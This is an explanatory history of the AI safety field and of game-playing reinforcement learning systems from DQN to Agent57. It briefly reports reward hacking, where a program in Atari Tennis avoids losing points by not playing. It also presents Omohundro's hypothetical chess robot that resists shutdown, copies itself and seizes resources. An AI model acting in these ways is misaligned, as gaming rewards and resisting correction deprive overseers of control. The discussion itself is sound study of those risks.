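# How AI safety became a research field in the 2010s, and the part played by game-playing systems

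## What was AI research like around 2010, and who worried about it?

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. The people who started the field worried mainly that a very capable system would escape human control and do damage from which humanity would never recover. Around 2010, at most a few dozen people worked on that possibility. By 2019, the subject had research groups at major laboratories and universities, its own funders and a technical literature. Over the same years, programs that learn by trial and error progressed from Atari video games to Go, chess and shogi, where they beat the strongest opponents available. People disagree about how much the games contributed to the field's growth.

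### How a program learns from reward

Computer scientists use the word agent for a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The program in a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, uses sensors to detect dirt, walls and battery charge, and chooses a move several times a second. An engineer could write a rule for every situation the robot might meet. Or the engineer could give the program a reward, which is a number it receives after each action, and let it learn which actions bring the most reward. The vacuum cleaner might gain a point for every gram of dust it collects and lose a point whenever it hits the furniture.

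Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each gram of dirt it picks up, and a bare corridor connects a nearly clean living room to a filthy kitchen. Driving down the corridor earns nothing, while another lap of the living room earns a point or two, so a program that considered only the next point would never leave. A typical learning program therefore estimates how much reward each action will lead to in the long run, and corrects that estimate after every attempt. The first time the robot happens to enter the kitchen and picks up thirty grams, its estimate for going through the kitchen door rises. On later runs the estimate for driving down the corridor rises too, because the corridor leads to the door, and the correction gradually spreads back to the living room. Programmers don't have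 to specify that corridors are useful. They also haven't told the program what the points are for, and much of the later argument about safety concerns that omission.

If the machine can distinguish only a few hundred situations, the estimates fit in a table. A camera image can take far too many forms for that, so the program needs a way to treat similar images alike. One way is a neural network, which consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights to bring the final output closer to the right one. The standard procedure is backpropagation, which indicates how a machine should change the internal parameters of each layer, according to *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). "Deep" refers to the number of layers.

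### Specialised programs and an unfashionable method

Most AI systems of the time did only one job. By 2007 computers could play a perfect game of checkers, and in 2011 IBM's Watson beat the best human contestants at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists both among the milestones of the period. Neither program could do the other's job. Researchers call such systems narrow, as opposed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. According to a profile in TIME, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997. Shane Legg, then a young software engineer, came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with his former employer, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel.

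Neural networks were out of favour in much of the field. LeCun and colleagues recalled in 2015 that computer-vision and machine-learning researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks, the type suited to images, until one won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory had worked on such networks for years, called this misleading in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He pointed to a 2011 contest in which a convolutional network recognised traffic signs twice as well as people and three times as well as the nearest rival program. The quarrel is partly about credit. The traffic-sign result shows that the networks worked before 2012, but it is weaker evidence of how many researchers were using them.

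The best record of what leading researchers thought about the distant future comes from a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, who would help start Google Brain in 2011, and Oren Etzioni, later a public critic of the idea that superintelligence is a threat. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of gene splicing. The panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), limited the comparison in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists had faced a sudden and urgent development, while AI scientists openly described their own progress as "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

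The panel doubted that computers would soon start designing computers more intelligent than themselves, and was sceptical of any large-scale loss of control. Its members suggested outreach to explain to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. But they agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an "intelligence explosion". The document is the chairs' summary, so it doesn't show how much individual members disagreed. A few years later, in the talk slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman summed up the general sentiment as careful study without urgency, and added that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist.

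Talking about AGI carried some risk to a researcher's reputation. In 2010 Legg co-founded the London company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, with AGI as its explicit aim. Legg used to raise AGI and its dangers with job applicants to see how they reacted, because, as he told TIME in 2023, many people found that sort of thing "completely bonkers". He also recalled that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both thought he was "pretty crazy" for expecting human-level AI by about 2028. A magazine report reposted by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes Hassabis on a San Francisco stage in August 2010, stalling in mid-sentence before he brought himself to say "AGI". The pause is weak evidence, but it fits Legg's recollections and the tone of the AAAI panel.

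### The Singularity Institute

The worry was much older than the organisations. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion" that far surpassed human intelligence. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to remain under control.

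A small Californian charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took its purpose from this idea. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins from Good's proposal and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. The institute, now called MIRI, says on its website that the founders originally wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that getting such a machine to share human values would be a serious problem, and most of the research turned to that.

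After the turn, the institute still wanted such an AI to be built. Until 2006 the mission on its tax forms was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in early 2011 its staff still described their work as groundwork for a future team that would build one. They thought such a project might cost several million dollars a year.

Much of the institute's influence came through the internet. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about rationality and the future, where Yudkowsky wrote long series of posts on human reasoning, morality and AI. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used those posts to start a community site, LessWrong. The institute valued the site partly as a place to recruit, and many participants in its visiting fellows programme first heard of it there. From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran a yearly conference, the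 Singularity Summit, which covered robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI.

The most detailed account of the institute at this stage is a set of interview notes by Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who spoke with Jasen Murray and other staff (Karnofsky 2011). The institute had four full-time employees, with salaries from $36,000 to $80,000. A few researchers and fellows received room and board, and some of them also received $1,500 a month. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and took in $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. These were rough figures from a conversation, but they are consistent with the one exact number in the notes, gross receipts of $631,794 for 2009.

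Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts into two books on rationality. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals, largely for prestige. Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the scientific literature on subjects such as diet. A central theoretical question was how to build a program that could keep rewriting its own source code without changing its overall goal.

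Karnofsky accepted more of the premises than most outsiders did. He agreed that a hostile or indifferent advanced AI was an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, but he doubted that this team would do anything about it. He saw few impressive achievements, and the team's publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. He said the people best placed to judge the arguments were "more or less ignoring you". Staff replied that Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, endorsed them, and that their push to publish was meant to address this complaint.

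Some researchers who took AGI seriously disagreed with the Singularity Institute. In a blog post from before DeepMind, quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg gave his impression that the institute trusted only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct system. He thought that relying on a single effort "spells almost certain failure" and preferred to back several promising teams. Goertzel, a formal adviser to the institute, published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* in October 2010, after the institute's sympathisers had left many hostile comments on a post about his own AI project.

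The institute committed more fully to technical research only at the end of 2012. Its first research workshop, on logic, probability and reflection, ran for eight days that November. The four participants were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google (MIRI, 2013). The following February, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

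### The Future of Humanity Institute

The other early home for the subject was the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. In 2005 the computing author James Martin gave the university more than £70 million, and *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, traces the institute's start to a small portion of that gift. Bostrom called the institute "a little space" for working full-time on big-picture questions. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the money from Martin's school at Oxford at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012. Anders Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence and presents the history as his own perspective, neither unbiased nor complete.

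FHI at first worked mainly on subjects other than AI. Its first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, examined the ethics of enhancing human abilities. In those early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic, sometimes on less relevant topics, to keep the institute funded. FHI in its early years and the Singularity Institute in 2011 had about eight salaried staff between them, several of whom worked on something other than AI.

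The two groups knew each other well. Hanson was a research associate of FHI, and Yudkowsky spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. FHI moved towards AI more or less by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risks in general, and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, where Hassabis spoke, and gave attendees an early manuscript of the book. It hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. The early manuscript, the conference and both appointments came before DeepMind first published its Atari results in December 2013, so the games cannot be why these people became concerned.

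### What to call the subject

The early groups used different names for their work. "Machine ethics" goes back to a 1987 article in *AI Magazine* by Mitchell Waldrop, who argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it. Yudkowsky preferred "Friendly AI" and published the first full version of his *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, says Yudkowsky meant an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity and generally benevolent. "Friendly AI" entered the standard university textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, with its third edition in December 2009.

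Yampolskiy and Spellchecker credit Roman Yampolskiy, a computer engineer at the University of Louisville and the first of the two authors, with coining "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010, and "AI Safety" as its short form. They claim only the first peer-reviewed use, at a conference in 2011, and accept that others may have used the phrase informally. They also note that a 1995 engineering article had "Safe AI" in its title. Murray added a comment about "AI safety outreach" to Karnofsky's notes without explaining the term, so it was probably already in use at the Singularity Institute by early 2011. By 2016 "AI safety" was the usual name for the field.

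The term "alignment" came later. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who joined the institute in 2014, trace the term "AI alignment problem" to *Corrigibility*, a paper they wrote that year with Benja Fallenstein and Armstrong about machines that do not resist correction. They say their circle had previously written of the "friendly AI problem", and others of the "control problem". As with "AI safety", the people credited with the term are the source of the claim. Alignment is narrower than safety. It means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, whereas safety can cover any way of preventing harm, including keeping a system confined.

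The institute also changed its name, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though histories give different dates. Burden dates the change to 2012, but the announcement from MIRI (2013) is dated 30 January 2013. The confusion is understandable because the institute had agreed to give up the old name in December 2012, when it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, an unrelated organisation. It consulted researchers about the new name, and some said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".

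## How did one learning program come to play dozens of games?

When Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, he already had a formal definition of what the company wanted to build. He had worked it out with Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) identified the common features of definitions proposed by psychologists and other experts, and defined intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a maze or a factory.

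They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V is the total reward it can expect to collect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The sum includes every environment a computer could simulate.

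The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer simple explanations to score better on average, so they gave simpler environments more weight.

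Under this definition, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It collects nearly all the available reward in chess, a single environment with a small weight, and almost none in any other. A crude program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed would score higher, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter pointed out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

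Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accepted this and said they were offering a definition that others might approximate with a test. Legg and Veness attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A practical test can avoid the dispute over weights by using a fixed list of varied tasks and reporting the result on each.

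### Atari games as a test of breadth

Joel Veness, Legg's co-author, also helped to build such a test at the University of Alberta. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes software that connects learning programs to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The software passes the screen image to the program, accepts joystick commands and reports changes in the score as reward. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory and its joystick allows 18 different actions, so the games are far simpler than modern ones, but they are varied and people find them challenging. Companies had designed them long before for human customers, so researchers couldn't be accused of inventing tasks to suit their own methods.

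Bellemare and colleagues proposed that researchers tune a program on a few games and then test it on others. They tuned their own programs on five games and tested them on 50 more, drawn at random from a list of 123. One of their methods, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games and much worse on the others. The learning programs beat trivial strategies, such as pressing one button throughout, in 40 of the 55 games. In Tennis, the best strategy was to avoid losing points by not playing, an early instance of what researchers later called reward hacking.

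They also tried two search methods that didn't learn. These programs saved the state of the game, simulated many possible continuations and chose the most promising action. Together, they beat both the learners and the trivial strategies in 49 of the 55 games. But they ran their simulations on a perfect copy of the game and took about 15 seconds to choose each action. Learning programs had no such copy, and at the time they also relied on people to decide which features of the screen they should receive.

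### How DQN works

DeepMind removed the hand-designed features by training a convolutional neural network directly on the screen image. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) described the result, called a deep Q-network or DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had already combined neural networks with reinforcement learning in the early 1990s in TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing itself. Attempts to repeat its success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. There was also a theoretical worry, since the estimates in such a system can grow without limit instead of settling down.

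DQN starts with the last four screen images. In Breakout, one image shows where the ball is, but it takes several to show which way the ball is moving. The program converts the images to shades of grey and shrinks each to 84 by 84 pixels. The network takes the pixel values as input and produces one output for each available action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Each output, called a Q-value, estimates the total future reward if the program takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards.

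The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but it makes some moves at random because it might otherwise never discover a better action. All its moves are random at the start of training, and the share falls to one in ten over the first million frames. The program chooses an action on every fourth frame, about 15 times per second of play, and repeats that action on the frames in between.

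The rule for correcting the estimate after each action is called Q-learning:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best next value − old value)

Suppose that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, the Q-value for "move left" is 2.0. The program moves left and gains a reward of 1. On the next screen, the highest Q-value is 3.0. With a discount of 0.9, the new estimate for moving left is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, which is 1.7 higher than the old one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program raises the Q-value by a tenth of that difference, to 2.0 + 0.17 = 2.17. The program makes only a small change because 3.0 is itself an estimate.

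The discount makes later rewards count for less. DQN multiplied a reward's value by 0.99 for each choice between the present and the reward. At 15 choices a second, a reward half a minute away counted for only about a hundredth of its value.

In a table, the program could replace 2.0 with 2.17. A neural network has no separate entry for each screen, so the program adjusts the network's weights to move the output closer to 3.7. This also changes the outputs for similar screens, which lets DQN handle screens that did not appear in its training but also causes the instability. Two further techniques kept the learning stable.

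The first, experience replay, stores the most recent million frames of play along with the actions and rewards. The program learns from small random batches of these frames. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that learned from them in order would spend long stretches on one kind of situation. If the current best action were to move left, for example, most of the new data would come from the left side of the screen, which could reinforce the program's preference for moving left. Random batches mix old and new situations, and the program can learn from each stored experience many times.

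The second device is a target network, which DeepMind added after the 2013 paper. Raising the Q-value of an action often raises the estimates for the next screen too. Those estimates are part of the target, so the target also rises, and each increase can lead to another. DeepMind therefore kept an older copy of the network to calculate the targets and replaced it with the current one only at intervals. In the worked example, the 3.0 would come from the older copy.

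### Seven games, then 49

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on seven games. The table gives DQN's average score on each game, the better score from two earlier learning methods, and the score of an expert human player with about two hours of practice on each game.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN | Expert human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
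| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the earlier learners in every game tested and the human player in three. The paper claims only to have beaten all previous approaches on six games, because an evolutionary method had a higher best score on Space Invaders. DQN scored far below the human on Seaquest and Q\*bert, which Mnih and colleagues attributed to the games' need for strategies that extend over long periods.

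The version that made DQN famous appeared in *Nature* in February 2015, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues. They used a larger network and five times as much training, and tested DQN on 49 games. It outscored the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them. On 29 it achieved more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, which was their threshold for human-level play. They measured the percentage from the level of random play, so if random play earned 100 points and the tester 1,100, the threshold would be 850. Some newspapers wrote that DQN had equalled or beaten a professional on more than half the games, which is a stronger claim than the threshold supports.

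In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball through it, so that the ball bounced behind the wall and destroyed bricks from the back. Jacobson (2015), in *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games*, reported that the research team had not thought of the tactic. The network's estimates show that it had learned to predict the benefit. They were about 17 while the program was clearing the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 as the ball was about to break through, and passed 23 once it had.

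DQN failed completely at Montezuma's Revenge. The player's explorer has to climb ladders, cross gaps and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key, and the player scores no points before then. A program that begins by pressing buttons at random almost never gets to the key, so it has no reward to learn from. Bellemare and colleagues had already said in 2012 that the game needed planning far beyond their methods. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) improved the results by starting the program from points that human players had reached, so that people did part of the exploration.

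More computing power helped with many of the other games. DeepMind researchers spread DQN's playing and learning across many machines, and *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reported that this version outscored the single-machine one on 41 of the 49 games. Until then it had been unclear whether DQN would keep improving with more computation.

### What "general-purpose" meant

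Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, called DQN the first demonstration of "a general purpose learning agent" that could go from raw pixels to actions in a wide variety of tasks. The generality was in the learning procedure. DeepMind used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all 49 games, but trained a new network from scratch for each, so each network could play only one game.

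Hassabis said at the press conference that DQN could not transfer what it learned from one situation to another, and added that even toddlers can. The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial intelligence can learn Atari games from scratch, say scientists* wrongly reported that DQN could apply its strategies to games it had not played before. By the Kasparov standard, a trained DQN was not much better than Deep Blue, since it could not play a new game without retraining. But adapting it took less work, because DeepMind could run the same training again for a new Atari game without writing new code.

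In 2013 the researchers used the same settings for every game, with one small exception. The program acted only on every fourth frame, which hid the lasers in Space Invaders because they blink at that rate. The researchers switched to every third frame for that game. In 2015 they solved the problem for all games by combining each frame with the one before.

The researchers also chose a kind of network suited to images and told the program how many actions each game allowed and how many lives were left. During training, they counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1, so that one learning rate would work in games with very different scoring. They chose the settings by an informal search on five of the 49 games. The program needed much less help than earlier ones, but somewhat more than the pixels and the aim of a high score, the only information Hassabis mentioned to reporters.

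Mnih and colleagues reported training DQN on each game for 50 million frames, or around 38 days of play. (This counts only the frames on which the program acted. With the skipped ones, the console produced about 200 million.) The human tester had about two hours of practice, so DQN had roughly 450 times as much. Reports that DQN learned "in hours" therefore understate its training. Hassabis himself said in the BBC's *Google machine learns to master video games* that the system worked out a new game "after a few hours of game play". Gibney (2015) wrote of "several hours on each game" in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, and the claim also appears in Physics Today's *Computer learns to play classic video games* (2015).

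The shorter figure probably comes from a 2014 demonstration of Breakout. According to Scientific American's *AI Software Teaches Itself Video Games*, Hassabis showed a program that was better than most people after two hours of training and found the tunnel after four. Those were presumably hours of computer time, and a computer can run Atari games up to a hundred times faster than normal. Breakout was also one of DQN's best games. At the 2015 press conference, Volodymyr Mnih, the paper's first author, said that learning took several weeks. The difference matters because some people, including Stuart Russell, emphasized how quickly the program had learned when they later explained their concern about AI.

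Outside researchers were impressed anyway. Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, told Gibney that combining the technique with deep learning was "a big deal". Hassabis called the work a first baby step, and said in Popular Science's *Google’s New AI Plays Atari Games As Well As You Can* that smart, general-purpose machines were "many decades off".

### Go, chess and shogi

DeepMind's next famous program, AlphaGo, played only Go. The methods that worked in chess had not worked well in Go, because a typical position offers about 250 legal moves and nobody had found a good formula for judging who was ahead. AlphaGo used neural networks for both problems. A policy network gave each possible move a probability, and a value network estimated the chance of winning from a position.

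AlphaGo combined its policy and value networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which is related to the more successful search method that Bellemare and colleagues had tried on Atari. In each trial, it started from the current position and followed moves that the policy network rated as likely or that had turned out well so far. When it reached a position it had not yet examined, it estimated its chance of winning, partly from the value network and partly by playing the game out quickly to the end. It then used this estimate to update its estimates for all the moves on the way. After many thousands of trials, it played the move it had explored most.

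In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players, in Seoul and won 4–1. AlphaGo was a step towards generality because it showed that learned judgement could guide a search in a game where hand-written judgement had failed. In other respects it was less general than DQN. Its policy network first learned to imitate people from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind also gave AlphaGo the rules and Go-specific information, such as how many empty points surrounded each group of stones.

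AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned without the human games, starting from random moves and playing only against itself. A single network both suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search then examined the position more thoroughly, so it usually chose a better move than the network had first suggested. Training adjusted the network to better match the search's choices and the actual results of the games, which made the next searches stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. People still supplied the rules and the knowledge that a Go position stays equivalent when the board is rotated or reflected.

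Two months later AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Like DQN, it used one algorithm for several games and trained a separate network from scratch for each, but it played at a far higher standard. Its settings were nearly the same for Go, chess and shogi. DeepMind provided the rules of each game and a way of encoding its board and moves as numbers. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, lost six and drew the rest. It also beat AlphaGo Zero at Go and the leading program Elmo at shogi.

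AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after about four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games. Over the full nine hours of chess training, it played 44 million games against itself, far more than any person could play in a lifetime.

A program that knows a game's rules has a considerable advantage because it can work out the results of a move before making it. A robot working in a kitchen has no equivalent set of rules. In late 2019, DeepMind's MuZero reduced the reliance on known rules by learning its own model of what follows from each action. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also played Atari games.

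### Dota 2, StarCraft II and the rest of Atari

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board and take turns. Two projects moved to video games in which opponents act at the same time and much of the map is hidden. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory founded in 2015, chose Dota 2, where two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes. Its system, OpenAI Five, controlled each of the five characters with a copy of the same network and learned by playing itself. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

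OpenAI Five showed that fairly standard reinforcement learning could handle thousands of decisions in a row if it had enough experience. The system trained for ten months and accumulated about 45,000 years of play. It learned only one game, with only 17 of the more than 100 characters, so it was no broader than DQN. OpenAI gave it a numerical description of the game instead of the screen. Engineers wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy. They also designed a reward that gave points for gold, kills and other signs of progress, because a reward for winning alone would have come too rarely.

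DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player builds an economy and an army. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server with each of the game's three races. AlphaStar had to choose among an enormous number of possible commands and scout for information its opponent was hiding. In such a game, a program that learns by simple self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, so DeepMind trained a league of programs, some of them only to find weaknesses in the others.

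AlphaStar relied more on people than AlphaZero did. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero without human examples but returned to them for harder games. AlphaStar began by imitating nearly a million recorded human games, and DeepMind continued to use human strategies to guide its later training. AlphaStar also used a separate network for each race.

Meanwhile, other researchers kept working on the Atari games where DQN had failed. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, found that research groups were evaluating their programs in increasingly different ways, which sometimes made their results hard to compare. By then the usual collection had grown to 57 games, and a program could have a high average while scoring almost nothing on a few of them.

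DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020) was the first program to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 games. It received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which gave it something to learn from in Montezuma's Revenge before it had scored any points. It also learned a range of strategies, from very exploratory ones to ones that concentrated on the score, and these discounted distant rewards by different amounts. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, the program used a "meta-controller" to learn the different games. This component chose among the strategies during training, which set how much the program explored and how far ahead it looked. Researchers had previously fixed both in advance for all games.

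Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of practice, according to Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*. That is about 42 years of play at normal speed and some 400 times what DQN had for each game. The researchers modified Agent57 to reach the same benchmark about 200 times faster. People had designed the bonus for unfamiliar situations, and both programs still started from scratch with every new game.

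## Why would a machine that maximises a score be dangerous?

DQN, AlphaZero and Agent57 all learned to make a number as large as possible. Years before DeepMind built them, a few writers argued that a far more capable machine of this kind could do enormous harm even if its goal looked innocent. For example, at a conference on AGI in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned that unless its designers took great care, a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Omohundro (2009) said in *AGI-08 Talk* that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

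The argument behind the warning has four premises. Machines may one day far exceed human ability. A highly capable machine can have almost any goal. People can't easily write down everything they care about, so the goal they give a machine will probably be slightly wrong. And almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal and gather resources. If all four are true, a very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal may resist correction and do great harm, even if its builders meant well.

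### Machines beyond human ability

The first premise goes back to I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". Good sketched the idea in 1959, six years before the well-known version, and Alan Turing made a similar prediction in 1951. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Turing expected machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" soon after they began to think, and to take control at some stage.

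Yudkowsky (2006) complained in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein instead of humans in general. On a scale from amoeba to human, he wrote, the range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot. A machine that had recently looked stupid might therefore soon be more intelligent than any human.

To explain how slow progress could turn fast, he used the arithmetic of a nuclear chain reaction, with k as the average number of further improvements that follow from each improvement a program makes to itself. If k is 0.9994, one improvement eventually produces about 1,700 in all, and then the process dies out. If k is 1.0006, the process can continue without limit. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly and steadily added layers of uranium and graphite to a pile, which could sustain a reaction once it had 57 layers.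 The analogy makes a sudden jump easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that k will pass 1 for AI. It might not, if improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Paul Christiano, one of the four participants in the Singularity Institute's first research workshop, argued against expecting a sudden jump in AI capability, because slightly worse versions usually come before a new technology, especially when many people are trying to build it. A research group called AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and found that they were rare. Burden accepts both points but thinks they barely weaken the argument, because machines could also take control gradually. Gradual progress would, however, improve the chances of preventing this, because people would have time to see a moderately capable system misbehave and to design the next one differently.

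### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that we cannot rely on a very intelligent machine to be wise. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at nearly every point on the graph. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could apply that skill to counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi for ever. He thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

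People resist this idea partly because they tend to imagine other minds as human. Yudkowsky's example was the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably didn't consider whether a giant insect would be attracted to a human. Evolution gave people hunger, loyalty and a concern for their reputation, but an engineer who builds a program from scratch may include none of these.

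Reinforcement learning makes a similar division. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, whose own proposals Yudkowsky had criticised, wrote that it separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them (Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*). DeepMind could use one learning procedure for both Pong and Breakout because it works with whatever reward the game supplies. If DeepMind had reversed the sign of the score, the same procedure would have trained DQN to lose.

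The philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and act on it. Some philosophers think that moral facts exist and that anyone who fully understood them would feel moved to obey. If they are right, a superintelligence would realise that human lives matter more than the digits of pi. David Hume's answer would be that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom didn't want to depend on Hume, so he argued that even if some beliefs do motivate, a machine might have stronger desires that override them, or might become extremely good at planning without ever acquiring those beliefs.

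Bostrom also discussed the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom could agree, since the man could still be brilliant at planning.

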